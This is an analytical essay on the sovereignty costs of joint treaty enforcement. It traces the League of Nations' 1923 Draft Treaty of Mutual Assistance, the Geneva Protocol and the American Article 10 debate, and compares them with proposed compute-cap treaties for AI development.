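# Sovereignty Costs of Joint Enforcement in Arms Control and AI Treaties

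## Joint enforcement and what it can cost a state

Under joint enforcement of a treaty, a body of several states decides how to respond to a violation, instead of each state deciding alone. Governments first debated this at length after the First World War, when they tried to prevent another war by limiting weapons and had to consider how to respond to a government that kept building them. Most of the experience since then comes from arms control treaties, which limit the weapons states may build, hold or deploy. Since 2023, researchers have also drafted treaties that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), with international bodies to monitor the limits and in some cases change them. Two objections to joint enforcement bodies are about a century old, one about decisions passing to outsiders and the other about alliances. Both are easier to judge once it is clear what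 a state gives up by joining.

### Limits, detection and response

An arms control treaty sets limits and provides ways to detect violations and respond to them. A limit might be a maximum number of warships. Detection might rely on inspectors, satellites or records that the parties must hand over. Responses can range from a diplomatic protest to war.

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought that his contemporaries worried too much about detection and too little about response. In a January 1961 article quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether the violator gains in the end depends on the consequences of being found out. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its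 gains. If G is what a state gains by cheating, p is the chance that others catch it, and C is what it then suffers, the state can expect a net gain from cheating whenever G is larger than p × C. Better inspection can raise p only to 1, and if C is zero, even perfect inspection deters nobody.

Iklé considered four components of C: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond such restoration. Nobody decides the first, and the injured country decides the second and third. Much of C therefore depends on whether the injured country is strong and whether anyone else cares. Four decades later, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) still called Iklé's question the fundamental question of arms control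 compliance.

A treaty can set a limit in writing, but responding to a violation requires someone to establish the facts, judge that they amount to a violation, choose a response and supply the means for it. A great power can do all of this alone, but a small state can do little to a large violator, and friendly states would each prefer that others bear the cost of sanctions. This is the case for a joint body. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, argue that states make their promises more credible when they let an outside body monitor and perhaps enforce them, since each state then has less reason to break its word. They also cite research finding that sanctions work better when states run them through an international organisation.

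AI treaties have a further reason for joint enforcement. If a neighbour secretly builds ten battleships, a state can restore the balance by building ten of its own. But if the parties to an AI treaty signed because they believe a certain kind of AI system would endanger everyone, whoever built it, building a second one would not remove the danger. The response has to stop the violator, and few states could do that alone.

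### Why disarmament comes with guarantees

A state that gives up weapons wants to know who will defend it. This worry is greatest when disarmament succeeds, because a power that has kept or rebuilt its army is far more dangerous once nearly everyone else has disarmed. In Europe in the early 1920s, the power people had in mind was Germany, whose neighbours would face it with reduced forces.

The usual answer is a guarantee, a promise to assist a state if it is attacked or threatened, made so that it can accept limits on its own arms. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a British diplomat and one of the League of Nations' chief advocates, proposed a treaty under which every country that signed and cut its forces on the agreed schedule would have the immediate support of all the other signatories if anyone attacked it. His plan led to the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923.

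The exchange makes sense, but it depends heavily on the promise of help. A country that has scrapped its heavy guns gets little protection from a promise to consult. It will ask for help that comes automatically, or for a body that can order help quickly, and either one reduces the freedom of the states that are supposed to send it. The guarantors must also keep enough arms to honour their promise, so somebody has to decide how much disarmament is too much. Cecil's guarantee covered everyone, but the negotiators could guess whom they would most likely have to enforce it against.

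### The League of Nations

The League of Nations was the first standing organisation through which most of the world's states attempted joint enforcement. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles and took effect in January 1920. All members sat in the Assembly, the great powers formed the core of a smaller Council, and a permanent secretariat served both. Members promised to respect and protect one another's territory against outside aggression, and accepted that peace required them to reduce their armaments. If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the others were to apply economic sanctions. The Council could only recommend military force, so for the most serious decisions it was an advisory body, whose members remain free to do nothing. Many of the quarrels of the 1920s were about whether it should become an executive body, which decides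 on action that states must then take. The United States never joined. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) treats national sovereignty as the core issue in the American fight over membership, with authority and autonomy among the main questions.

### Why AI treaties aim at chips

Most of the AI treaty drafts count compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, much as naval treaties counted ships. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, as it works through text or other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single such step with two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters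 and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An inspector can also reach the same figure from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and run at 40 per cent of that in practice, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the run would last about 17 days. Anyone who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the training done there without examining any code. Large halls full of chips are harder to copy and hide than software, and few countries can make the most advanced chips, which is why *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would begin with an agreement among the United States, China and any other countries that host that manufacturing.

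An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, covers a wider range of mechanisms. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas.

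Compute has a weakness as a unit, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a treaty controlling only compute would leave the other two drivers of AI progress, data and algorithms, unrestricted. With better algorithms, the same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model next year than it does now. Limits on battleship tonnage also become outdated, but much more slowly. A treaty that limits FLOP therefore more or less requires someone to keep revising the limit, or to restrict some research as well, and the parties have to decide who will do this much sooner than they did with ships.

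### What counts as a sovereignty cost

Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, traces the term "sovereignty cost" to a 1994 discussion of American aid to postwar Europe. She and others work from the version that two political scientists, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, set out in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000). Abbott and Snidal describe sovereignty costs that range in severity from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", to a state's loss of authority over decisions in a whole field of policy, to deeper encroachments on sovereignty itself.

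Hathaway thinks the mild end of the range makes the term too broad. On a literal reading, any law that changes what a state does imposes a sovereignty cost, so the term would cover every treaty that works. She prefers to speak of reduced autonomy, and concludes that an agreement imposes little or no sovereignty cost if it gives no authority to an international institution.

Her complaint is fair, but her remedy removes too much for arms control. A state that has promised never to build a ship above a certain size has lost a choice, even if no foreign official rules on anything. A workable definition falls between the two. A sovereignty cost is the freedom to decide that a state gives up when it accepts a treaty obligation or an outside decision-maker. A change in outcome alone does not count, since a government may change its mind for many reasons and remain free to change it back. The money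 and staff that membership requires do not count either. Bradley and Kelley list those separately, as they do the penalties for breaking the rules.

The sovereignty cost depends on what the state would have done otherwise. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic. Both can accept the same restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But only Iran has the means or the interest to build a bomb, so its sovereignty cost is far higher. By the same reasoning, a ceiling on the largest training runs has almost no sovereignty cost for a country without large data centres.

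They also warn that the term can mislead, because making treaties is itself something that sovereign states do. Whether a state's consent cancels the cost is a dispute of its own. Settling it requires knowing what the state consented to, and people who argue about sovereignty tend to run together four quite different losses:

1. The state must follow a rule.
2. Someone else decides how the rule applies.
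3. Outsiders enter its territory.
4. The state cannot leave.

The most common confusion is between following a rule and submitting to someone else's decision. Most treaty articles are plain commitments. Bradley and Kelley cite the United Nations convention on migrant workers, in which 71 articles set out what states promise before the next establishes a committee, whose authority each state can accept to a different degree. They call any grant of authority to an international body a delegation, even when the body may only give opinions. For questions of enforcement, it is more helpful to limit the term to grants of power to make decisions that bind the states that granted it.

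One of the two losses can grow as the other shrinks. A precise rule restricts what a state can do but leaves little to interpret, while a vague one, such as a duty to help the victims of aggression, hardly constrains a government until somebody decides who the victim is. A decision-maker can also increase the sovereignty a state loses under an old rule without changing the rule's wording. In the late 1960s the United States agreed that the International Court of Justice could settle disputes under a convention on consular relations, which deals mostly with matters such as the immunity of consuls. One provision gives foreigners under arrest a right to certain information. From the late 1990s, as Bradley and Kelley recount, the court relied on that provision to decide cases about foreigners whom American states had sentenced to death. The United States left the jurisdiction agreement in 2005.

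The power to enter a state's territory is separate from the power to bind the state. Inspectors may be allowed into a plant only to record what they see, and a council may issue binding orders from another continent. A treaty can also combine the two powers. Under the convention that bans anti-personnel landmines, a majority of the parties present and voting can send a fact-finding mission to a country, which must then, within some limits, give it access to all areas and installations under its control. A weapons inspection can involve a state's territory, its relations with its own citizens, and its security, the three areas where Bradley and Kelley judge the sovereignty costs of delegating authority to be highest.

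A legal right to withdraw may be very useful to a state or almost useless. Bradley and Kelley consider how long an arrangement lasts, how much notice it requires, how easily a state can renegotiate it, and what else the state could lose by leaving. A country that left the European Court of Human Rights would risk losing its membership of the Council of Europe. The United States could leave the consular agreement with little else at stake because that agreement wasn't tied to anything else.

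### The state may agree while its parliament does not

Legal sovereignty belongs to the state as a whole. International law requires only that an authorised representative express the state's consent, and each country decides how its government reaches that decision. Constitutional control, by contrast, is the power of the authorities named in a national constitution, such as parliament, government and courts, to take a decision themselves. A government may therefore sign a treaty freely, leaving the state's legal sovereignty intact, and still bypass its parliament.

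Hathaway shows how this happens under the American constitution. Ordinary laws need both houses of Congress, while a treaty needs the president and two thirds of the Senate but not the House of Representatives. The president can make some agreements without either chamber. A government that cannot get a policy through its legislature may try to get it through a treaty instead, wherever the two processes differ. Hathaway cites research which found that governments become more likely to seek International Monetary Fund agreements as the number of domestic actors who can block legislation rises. That fits the pattern, although a loan with conditions is very different from a disarmament treaty. She adds that most countries ratify treaties much as they pass ordinary laws, so the gap between the two processes is unusually wide in the United States.

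A parliament can also vote for a treaty and lose control afterwards. Bradley and Kelley observe that in most international institutions only the executive represents a state, while the institutions increasingly do work that resembles lawmaking. The legislature then votes only on accession, and ministers or diplomats cast every later vote. The AI drafts may make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues call their numerical thresholds guesses, and suggest that a real agreement might leave such details out, much as the NPT left each country to settle the specifics of inspection with the IAEA. A parliament could then ratify the agreement before anyone had set the thresholds that matter most to its own industry.

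### Three cases

Suppose first that a treaty forbids its parties to build any battleship above 35,000 tons. An admiralty that wanted 45,000 tons has to give that up, but the treaty restricts the state only by giving it a rule to follow. Nobody else interprets the limit, no inspectors visit, and a party can withdraw after giving notice. Constitutional control is unchanged, since parliament approved the limit and still votes on the naval budget every year. The treaty's weakness is that each party must decide alone what to do if a rival builds a bigger ship.

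A treaty could also let a council order its members to send troops to a victim of aggression. The treaty's rule is short, and the council supplies nearly all of its content later, when it decides who attacked whom, which members must fight and how many troops they must send. Most governments would find this far harder to accept than the battleship limit, even though no foreigner enters the country that receives the order. Bradley and Kelley place military command among the powers with the highest sovereignty costs to delegate. If the council can only recommend, a state loses no legal authority but still faces pressure, which their article takes seriously as "soft delegation". Even a binding order may achieve less than it appears to. The United Nations Security Council can mandate a military operation, but it depends on states to offer soldiers case by case.

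An inspector who can stop a training run may involve all four losses. Suppose a treaty caps training at a certain number of FLOP, and an international agency's inspector in a company's data centre calculates that the current run will exceed the cap and orders a halt. The state must respect a limit, and an outsider applies it on the spot, on the state's own soil. If the agency also controls access to chips, the state may lose a great deal by leaving the treaty. In a purely domestic case, the company would expect to argue with a national regulator and then appeal to a national court.

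Small changes to this design can greatly change how much control a state gives up. If the inspector may only report, and the national regulator decides whether to halt the run, the state still admits the inspector but keeps the decision. *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting the agency lower the cap by itself, with limits that have legal force in the member countries. A state could then be bound by a stricter rule than the one it first accepted. Bradley and Kelley expect states to lose the most decision-making power where a body can make binding rules that individual states do not have to ratify. People who support or oppose "international inspection" of AI could have any of these designs in mind.

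### The two objections

The constitutional objection is that joint enforcement moves decisions on war, weapons or technology from the authorities named in a national constitution to a body those authorities do not control. The alliance objection is that the guarantees that persuade states to accept limits also divide them into rival blocs, because any promise to help a state is also a promise to act against someone else.

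It is hard to answer the constitutional objection and also reassure a state that is disarming. If a government answers the objection by keeping the council advisory, its disarming neighbour will find the general guarantee rather weak and seek a firmer promise from a few friendly states.

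## The 1923 draft treaty: a council that decides instead of advising

Under the Covenant, the League Council could only recommend the use of troops. The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance would have let the Council decide, for the states that joined the treaty, who had started a war, which countries had to help the victim and how many troops each had to send. The League sent the draft to its members in October 1923 and to non-members the following January, and 28 governments had replied by late September 1924. Several rejected the treaty because of the Council's new powers, while others complained that the Council would never manage to use them.

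The draft began as two plans. According to the League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), Cecil submitted one and Lieutenant-Colonel Réquin, a French officer, prepared the other. Cecil wanted a powerful Council, while Réquin relied on defence pacts between groups of states. The commission, which the Council had appointed to draw up proposals on armaments, merged the two plans in August 1923. A committee of the League's Assembly revised the text in September and gave the Council its strongest powers over troops.

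### From a complaint to an order

Article 2 of the League of Nations' *Text of the Treaty of Mutual Assistance* commits the parties, "jointly and severally", to help any one of them that is the target of a war of aggression, provided it has kept to its arms reductions. Articles 3 to 5 give the procedure for carrying out this basic promise.

Under Article 3, a party that feels threatened can notify the League's Secretary-General, who must summon the Council at once. The party may complain that another party has more arms than the treaty allows, or that the policy or preparations of any state, inside or outside the treaty, make it fear an outbreak of hostilities. If the Council finds reasonable ground to believe in the threat, it may take "all necessary measures", including every power listed in Article 5 except the appointment of a commander. A country that exceeded its arms limit could therefore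 face sanctions, and conceivably foreign troops, without having attacked anyone.

Article 4 applies once fighting has begun. Within four days of receiving notice, the Council must decide which parties are the victims of aggression and whether they may claim help under the treaty. All parties promise in advance to accept its decision, so a government that signs gives up the right to act on its own judgment of who the aggressor is.

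The draft treaty would have given the Council very little guidance on what counted as aggression. Article 1 excludes a war from the term "aggressive" only if the state waging it has accepted a unanimous Council recommendation, a court verdict or an arbitral award that its opponent has rejected, and does not intend to violate the opponent's independence or territory. For every other war, the members would have had to work out for themselves, within the four days, what aggression meant.

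Under Article 5, the parties must help the victim in whatever form the Council determines to be most effective. In particular, the Council may:

- (a) apply economic sanctions to the aggressor immediately;
- (b) call by name on the parties whose assistance it requires;
- (c) determine the forces that each of them must supply;
- (d) secure priority for the transport and communications that the operation needs;
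- (e) prepare a plan to fund the victim and the states that help it;
- (f) appoint the high command and define its task.

Suppose a large European state invades a small one after both have joined the treaty. By the fourth day the Council has named the victim. It then orders a blockade, calls on three neighbouring countries, tells each how many divisions to send and puts one general in charge of them all. A party in South America would have to join the blockade, but parties do not "in principle" have to join military, naval or air operations on another continent.

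The Assembly's committee had strengthened this wording since August. Under the August draft, which the League of Nations printed with the commission's report, the parties would help in the form that the Council "recommends". The Council would consult the states providing help before informing them of the forces "which it desires", and it could not call on particular countries by name. The committee removed these softer words, so the governments that objected to Article 5 in 1924 had reason to take its wording seriously. But even the August draft would have required the parties to accept the Council's choice of aggressor and allowed the Council to "decide" on economic sanctions.

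### The objection, premise by premise

The constitutional objection rests on four premises: the Council had until then only advised, the draft would let it decide, the decisions in question belonged to national authorities, and a seat on the Council would not make up for losing control over them. No government stated all four in order, but each appears in the replies.

Britain described the change most plainly in paragraph 12 of its reply, printed with the others in the League of Nations' *Treaty of Mutual Assistance*. It said the Council could only recommend action under Article 16 of the Covenant and only advise under Article 10, but the draft would make it "an executive body with very large powers, instead of an advisory body". Britain added that the Council was a most inappropriate body to control military forces. Australia agreed that the draft's Article 5 went far beyond what the Covenant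 allowed.

Both governments were right about military force. The draft would have changed less for economic sanctions, because the Covenant already obliged members to apply them. Under the draft, the Council would also have decided when they had to do so.

In June 1924 the United States said it could not join the treaty, citing the "constitutional organization" of its government and the fact that it was not a League member. It did not identify the clause of its constitution that stood in the way. In its note, printed in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Gibson)*, it reproduced Articles 2 to 5 in full but expressly declined to analyse them, observing only that the draft would "establish the competency of the Council" over the decisions in question. It also considered Article 17, which allowed states to join in part or on conditions, but concluded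 that the conditions it would need would leave its membership without any real effect.

Canada and Norway were more specific about who would lose the power to decide. Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, complained in his reply to the League of Nations that the draft would transfer the right to decide the scope of Canada's action from its Parliament to the Council. Norway recalled that when it joined the League, it had attached the greatest importance to the right of its constitutional authorities to decide for themselves whether the country took part in military operations. It argued that this right would become illusory if the Council could take a formal decision on the use of force. Sweden said much the same about its own entry into the League, and doubted that its parliament, the Riksdag, would accept any wider duty to send troops.

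King anticipated the reply that Canada would be represented when the Council decided what help Canada should give. He thought a Canadian representative would "hardly compensate for the, at least nominal, transfer of authority". The phrase "at least nominal" leaves open how much power would actually move. King's second objection applied regardless of Canada's representation. The draft would commit Canada to specific action "in circumstances incapable of present definition", so a parliament that approved the treaty would be approving wars without knowing what they would involve or who the opponents would be.

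He didn't trust the continental limit to protect Canada either. Canada belonged to the British Empire, so it would find it hard to stay out of a European war that drew in Britain. He also doubted that any state could safely take hostile action "upon the principle of limited liability". If Canada joined a blockade, the blockaded state might treat it as an enemy even if it had sent no soldiers.

Australia took the limit at face value and concluded that, being alone on its continent, it would have no duty to defend other countries and no right to be defended by them. On that reading of Article 5(b), the Council could hardly have ordered Australian troops anywhere, and the treaty would have restricted Australia's military freedom very little. Australia's complaint about the Council's powers therefore looks rather theoretical.

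### The Soviet Union's objection

The Soviet Union objected to who would hold the power, rather than appealing to its constitution. In a reply that the League of Nations received in March 1924, Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Council's proposed powers "equivalent to an international dictatorship". He argued that any system of coercion would become an instrument of aggressive policy in the hands of a dominant group of powers.

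Chicherin also thought that the Council usually could not tell who the aggressor was. In 1904 Japanese torpedo boats attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, which technically made Japan the aggressor. Politically, Chicherin blamed the tsar's aggressive policy towards Japan, but he did not consider Japan a victim either, because it had imperial ambitions in China and Korea. In such a case, the Council would have had to name one of the two countries as the aggressor within four days.

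His suspicion about the membership had some basis. *The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance*, a 1924 pamphlet by the Women's International League, a British peace group, counts ten seats on the Council. Four permanent seats belonged to great powers that had won the war. Of the six elected members, four had also been on the winning side and two had been neutral. The defeated states had no seat, and neither did the Soviet Union, although under Article 3 a party could denounce an outsider for its policy or preparations. Finland noticed that under the same article only parties to the treaty would be invited to the meeting, and asked for a correction.

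"Dictatorship" is still too strong a word for a body in which one vote could stop action. Either of the two neutral members could have prevented the eight victors from using the Council against a disarmed Germany or the Soviet Union. The victors' advantage was mainly their own power to block action. In its reply, a memorandum by eight experts, Germany observed that one supporter of the aggressor could prevent a finding against it. The great powers and their friends would usually have such a supporter on the Council, but an outsider might not.

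### Too strong and too weak

The League's staff summarised the replies for the Assembly in 1924. Their summary, the League of Nations' *General Scheme of the Provisions of the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance*, records the complaint that signatories would "abdicate part of their sovereignty in favour of the Council", followed immediately by the complaint that the unanimity rule would paralyse the same Council. Britain made both complaints. It feared an executive body with very large powers (paragraph 12), and it called the guarantee precarious because it depended on the explicit consent of each state that might have to help, whether a permanent or temporary member of the Council (paragraph 8).

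If every state can refuse, the reason for alarm about the executive body depends on who sits and who votes on each Council decision. Articles 3 to 5 contain most of these rules, and the rest follow from the general requirement that Council decisions be unanimous.

| Step | What the Council decides | Part played by a state without a regular seat |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Whether there is a threat, and how to remove it | Accuser and accused attend if they are parties, but their votes do not count |
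| Article 4 | Who the victim is, and whether it may claim help | Belligerents attend, but their votes do not count; the same normally goes for their partners in a defence pact |
| Article 5(a) | Economic sanctions | No invitation |
| Article 5(b) | Which states must help | No invitation |
| Article 5(c) to (f) | Forces, transport, money and command | The states named under (b) attend, and no clause removes their votes |

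A permanent member such as Britain would vote at every stage unless it was fighting in the war or had a defence pact with one side. Its vote alone could block a finding it disliked or its own selection under 5(b). Cecil and the British government were both right to say that nobody could order Britain to fight.

Norway had no Council seat in 1924, so it would have had no vote on who the aggressor was, though it would have promised to accept the decision. The Council could have ordered sanctions without Norway's vote, and Norway would have had to apply them, because Article 5(a) exempts only League members that have not signed. The Council could also have chosen Norway under Article 5(b) with no Norwegian present. Norway would have been invited only afterwards, to discuss forces, transport, money and command.

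Norway would probably have had a real vote in those discussions, because Articles 3 and 4 expressly exclude the votes of the states in dispute but not those of the states that have to help. It could then have opposed every proposed number of soldiers until the Council gave up. It is less certain that this would have been lawful, since Norway would already have promised to help in the form the Council determined.

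A Norwegian lawyer might have argued that Norway was entitled to a seat earlier, because Article 4 of the Covenant let states with a special interest in a matter sit as members of the Council, and Article 14 of the draft preserved all rights under the Covenant. But the drafters listed sub-paragraphs (c) to (f) by letter, which suggests they left out (b) on purpose.

The British description in paragraph 8 is thus accurate for permanent members but too generous for everyone else. Spain, which held an elected seat on the Council at the time, wrote in its reply to the League of Nations that it expected countries outside the Council to have misgivings, since they would have to act on the Council's decisions.

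Sweden saw that the draft failed on either of two readings. A recognised authority, which Sweden did not name, had argued that each state could decide for itself whether to send troops, so the treaty created only a moral obligation. Sweden replied that such a guarantee would be worth next to nothing and that no state would disarm because of it. Sweden itself read the draft as imposing a strict duty to help, with each state free only to give its opinion at the Council on whether aggression had taken place. It had serious objections to such a duty, because it had joined the League on the understanding that it could decide for itself about military sanctions. Article 15 of the draft would have given the Permanent Court of International Justice compulsory jurisdiction over the treaty's interpretation, so the Court might have ruled against a state that relied on the lenient reading.

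The Council could therefore be both too weak and too strong. Any member could block a decision, but once the Council made one, all parties had to comply. It therefore had much less power over states with seats than over the others. Still, the complaints cannot all be entirely right. If paragraph 8 is correct about every state that might have to help, Norway and Canada had much less to fear than they claimed. If Norway is correct, the guarantee was firmer than Britain claimed.

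Britain had another reason to dislike both features together. Its naval staff expected that a treaty properly carried out would require more British ships, because the Council would call for aircraft and warships first. A cautious government plans to keep its own promises and assumes that others may break theirs, so it would build the extra ships and still not rely on the guarantee. Britain could therefore call the treaty both burdensome and unreliable without contradicting itself, although such caution would count against almost any mutual promise of help.

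Romania objected to the same discretion that Norway feared, but for the opposite reason. The Council would decide how many troops to send, so it might send none and use only economic measures. A country that had scrapped its guns could not plan its defence around such uncertain help. The Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes (later Yugoslavia) wanted assistance to be absolute, unconditional and automatic, and said it could not entrust its safety to this draft.

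### The case for a council that decides

Cecil answered the constitutional objection with the unanimity rule. He told the British Institute of International Affairs in 1924 that nothing could happen without a unanimous Council, so Britain, as a member, could always decline an obligation it thought fell outside the treaty. He expected it would seldom want to, since he could not imagine a considerable disturbance in Europe that was not of the first importance to Britain. He admitted one serious difficulty, which was Britain's position at the centre of a worldwide empire.

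His answer works for Britain as a state, but Norway could not use it at the stages where it had no vote. It also doesn't fully meet King's point, because in practice the cabinet instructs the Council representative and so controls the veto. A cabinet that votes yes within four days commits the country, perhaps before its parliament has met. The veto also weakened the promise of help for countries that depended on it. If Britain could decline whenever it judged that a case fell outside the treaty, Estonia could not know in advance whether the British fleet would come.

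Some governments without a seat on the Council were still willing to accept its powers. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all bordered the Soviet Union, supported the draft in their replies to the League of Nations. Estonia was prepared to join once the text was final, though it mainly regretted that the obligations and guarantees were not the same for every party.

Latvia listed the Council's tasks, from naming the victim to directing a military plan, and concluded that the Council could not carry them out with experts it consulted only in a crisis. Latvia suggested a permanent military organisation. Finland asked how the Council could prepare a joint operation without such an organisation, and wanted easier voting rules and financial plans prepared in advance. Both countries' proposals would have given the Council more power, or at least more means, than the draft did.

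Belgium, which had a seat on the Council, also supported the draft. It valued the fact that states would exchange limited commitments for more precise and extensive ones, and it noted without complaint that the Council could "require" military help. It also noticed that the draft gave the Council no way to check whether states had disarmed, apparently out of concern for sovereignty, and it proposed a joint commission to do this.

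France and Czechoslovakia disputed that the draft would impose a new kind of duty. Members had already promised in the Covenant to protect one another, and France did not think a state could honourably repudiate that promise. Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, described the draft as the Covenant in concrete and practical form. The two governments were right that members already had a duty to help one another. But Norway had objected to losing the power to decide when that duty applied, and the promise to help did not settle who should have that power.

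France and Poland came closer to answering that question because they wanted to settle more in advance. France thought it possible to specify the most flagrant cases of aggression. The Council would then only have to acknowledge the facts in cases it had already recognised in a registered defence pact. Poland wanted the mere invasion of a neighbour's territory to count as a decisive fact. It also wanted each state to declare on joining how much help it could give, so that the Council could set obligations acceptable to each.

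A parliament would know much better what it was ratifying under such a treaty. The Council would still judge the facts, and a declaration made in peacetime might look very different in a war, but King's complaint about undefined circumstances would be much weaker. But France and Poland also asked for majority decisions when the Council was not unanimous, which would have removed the veto that Cecil was using to reassure the British.

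Beneš made the bluntest argument for the draft. He asked whether governments were prepared to use coercion against an aggressor. If not, he said, they should tell the small nations openly, and those nations would shape their policies accordingly. If they were, they should repair the draft's defects instead of treating them as a reason to stop. He conceded many of these defects, including the danger in the defence pacts, but compared abandoning the scheme to giving up knives because people cut their fingers. His argument shows that the objectors owed their neighbours either another form of protection or an admission that there would be none, though it does not show that the Council was the right body to decide on war.

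Britain instead proposed a conference on arms reduction that would include states outside the League, and Norway preferred peaceful policies and general disarmament without military guarantees. Neither proposal would have reassured Estonia much. Across all the replies, states close to Germany or the Soviet Union tended to find the Council too weak, while those protected by a sea or a tradition of neutrality tended to find it too strong. The pattern is imperfect, since the Netherlands bordered Germany and still rejected an organisation that it thought rested on might instead of right. But the pattern suggests that a government's view of the Council's powers depended at least as much on how likely the government was to need them as on its country's constitution.

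### How the draft failed

The draft had considerable support in principle. On 28 July 1924 Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that five countries were generally in favour and that the Soviet Union and the United States could not accept it (Hansard, 1924). More replies arrived in August. Politis and Benes (1924), in *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments*, counted eighteen governments that had approved the draft in principle. New Zealand later described the same replies as the principal nations' rejection of the treaty. Both descriptions are possible, since a government could praise the principle and refuse the text, as Romania did.

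Which states ratified the treaty mattered more than how many did. Under Article 18, it would take effect in Europe only after five states had ratified it, including three of the four with permanent seats on the Council (Britain, France, Italy and Japan). The Women's International League thought Japan unlikely to take much interest in a treaty mainly about European conditions, and without Japan the other three would all have to ratify. After Britain refused in July 1924, the approval of smaller countries could do very little.

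An unofficial American group had meanwhile proposed a way around the Council, in a draft that the League of Nations compared with the official one. The draft defined the aggressor as the state that refused to accept the jurisdiction of an international court. Other states could then seize the aggressor's property or deny it legal protection, but each remained free to decide on military action. The Council would have been "hardly more than an advisory body". A threatened country would have gained a clear statement of who was in the wrong, but no assurance of military help.

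### The Geneva Protocol

In September 1924 the League's Assembly replaced the draft with the Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, usually called the Geneva Protocol. MacDonald had rejected the Treaty of Mutual Assistance two months earlier. He and Édouard Herriot, the French prime minister, proposed the resolution that led to the new plan. Beneš and the Greek delegate Nikolaos Politis presented the Protocol.

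The main addition was compulsory arbitration. Politis and Beneš explained that states which might have to rescue others wanted assurance that those others would first try to settle their disputes peacefully. Under the Protocol, every dispute would go to a form of peaceful settlement that ended in a final decision. Where international law contained no rule, the arbitrators would decide on grounds of equity. A state that resisted would face sanctions, whose severity would depend on how far it resisted. A country that used force with the League's authority would be "the agent and the organ of the community", as Politis and Beneš put it, and would no longer be acting on its private initiative.

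The Protocol also provided a simpler way to identify an aggressor. Under Article 10, the Council had to presume that a state was the aggressor if it went to war after refusing arbitration or in defiance of an award, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. One friendly member could therefore no longer save an aggressor from condemnation, as it could under the 1923 draft. Under Article 11, each state had a duty to help only as far as its geographical position and armaments allowed.

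This reduced the Council's discretion, which Britain and the Soviet Union had complained about, but it did not return the decision to national parliaments. A country could be obliged to act because two other states had quarrelled and one had ignored an arbitrator, even though its own legislature had no part in either event. The Protocol therefore did much more to address the objection that a political council would judge unfairly than to address Norway's.

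The Assembly approved the Protocol unanimously at the start of October 1924. Miller counted sixteen signatures and one ratification, by Czechoslovakia, in *The Geneva Protocol*. Delegates in Geneva agreed much more quickly than the governments that would have to carry out the duties.

New Zealand complained about this speed in its *Memorandum on the Protocol for Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925), written in January. It protested that the Assembly's committees had taken barely more than three weeks to prepare a document with wide effects on the Covenant. The text had reached the New Zealand government only in December, and Britain was supposed to answer in March, which left no time for the prime ministers of the Empire to consider it together. New Zealand also rejected the claim that the Protocol merely defined duties that states already had under the Covenant. It granted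 that if this were true, Britain and the Dominions (the Empire's self-governing members) might have agreed even at short notice. But it said it would be absurd to accept such duties now on the mere chance that Germany and Russia would later join in disarmament.

These complaints are partly about procedure, but they bear on constitutional control because a government that receives a treaty in December and must answer by March can hardly study it, consult its allies and prepare its parliament. South Africa objected to the substance. Its ministers declined even to suggest amendments because they expected any acceptable substitute to extend the Covenant's obligations, which they believed was against the country's interests and its people's wishes.

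By then an election had removed MacDonald's government. On 12 March 1925 the new foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the League Council that Britain would not accept the Protocol, and it never came into force.

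## Who may commit a country to war

The League Council never gained the power to order states to fight. In 1945 the United Nations Charter gave the Security Council, on paper, most of the powers that Canada and Norway had objected to in 1924. Legislatures still vote on wars, but less often than their constitutions seem to require, and scholars disagree about how much international bodies have contributed to this.

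### Article 10 and the American Senate

Americans had this argument in 1919, four years before the 1923 draft. It was about Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant, in which members promised to protect one another's territory. According to the text in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the Council "shall advise upon the means" of keeping that promise. A senator could therefore read the article as a promise to fight or only to listen to the Council's advice. President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that year that the obligation was moral, binding in conscience but not in law, and that Congress could reject even unanimous advice from the Council.

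Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the committee, wanted this in writing. The second of his fourteen reservations said that the United States accepted no obligation to protect any other country, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, "unless in any particular case" Congress so provided. Congress would vote on each case instead of approving the guarantee once and leaving the rest to the president. Under Article 8, a state that had accepted the League's arms limits could exceed them only with the Council's agreement. Another reservation would let the United States exceed them without that agreement whenever it was at war or threatened with invasion.

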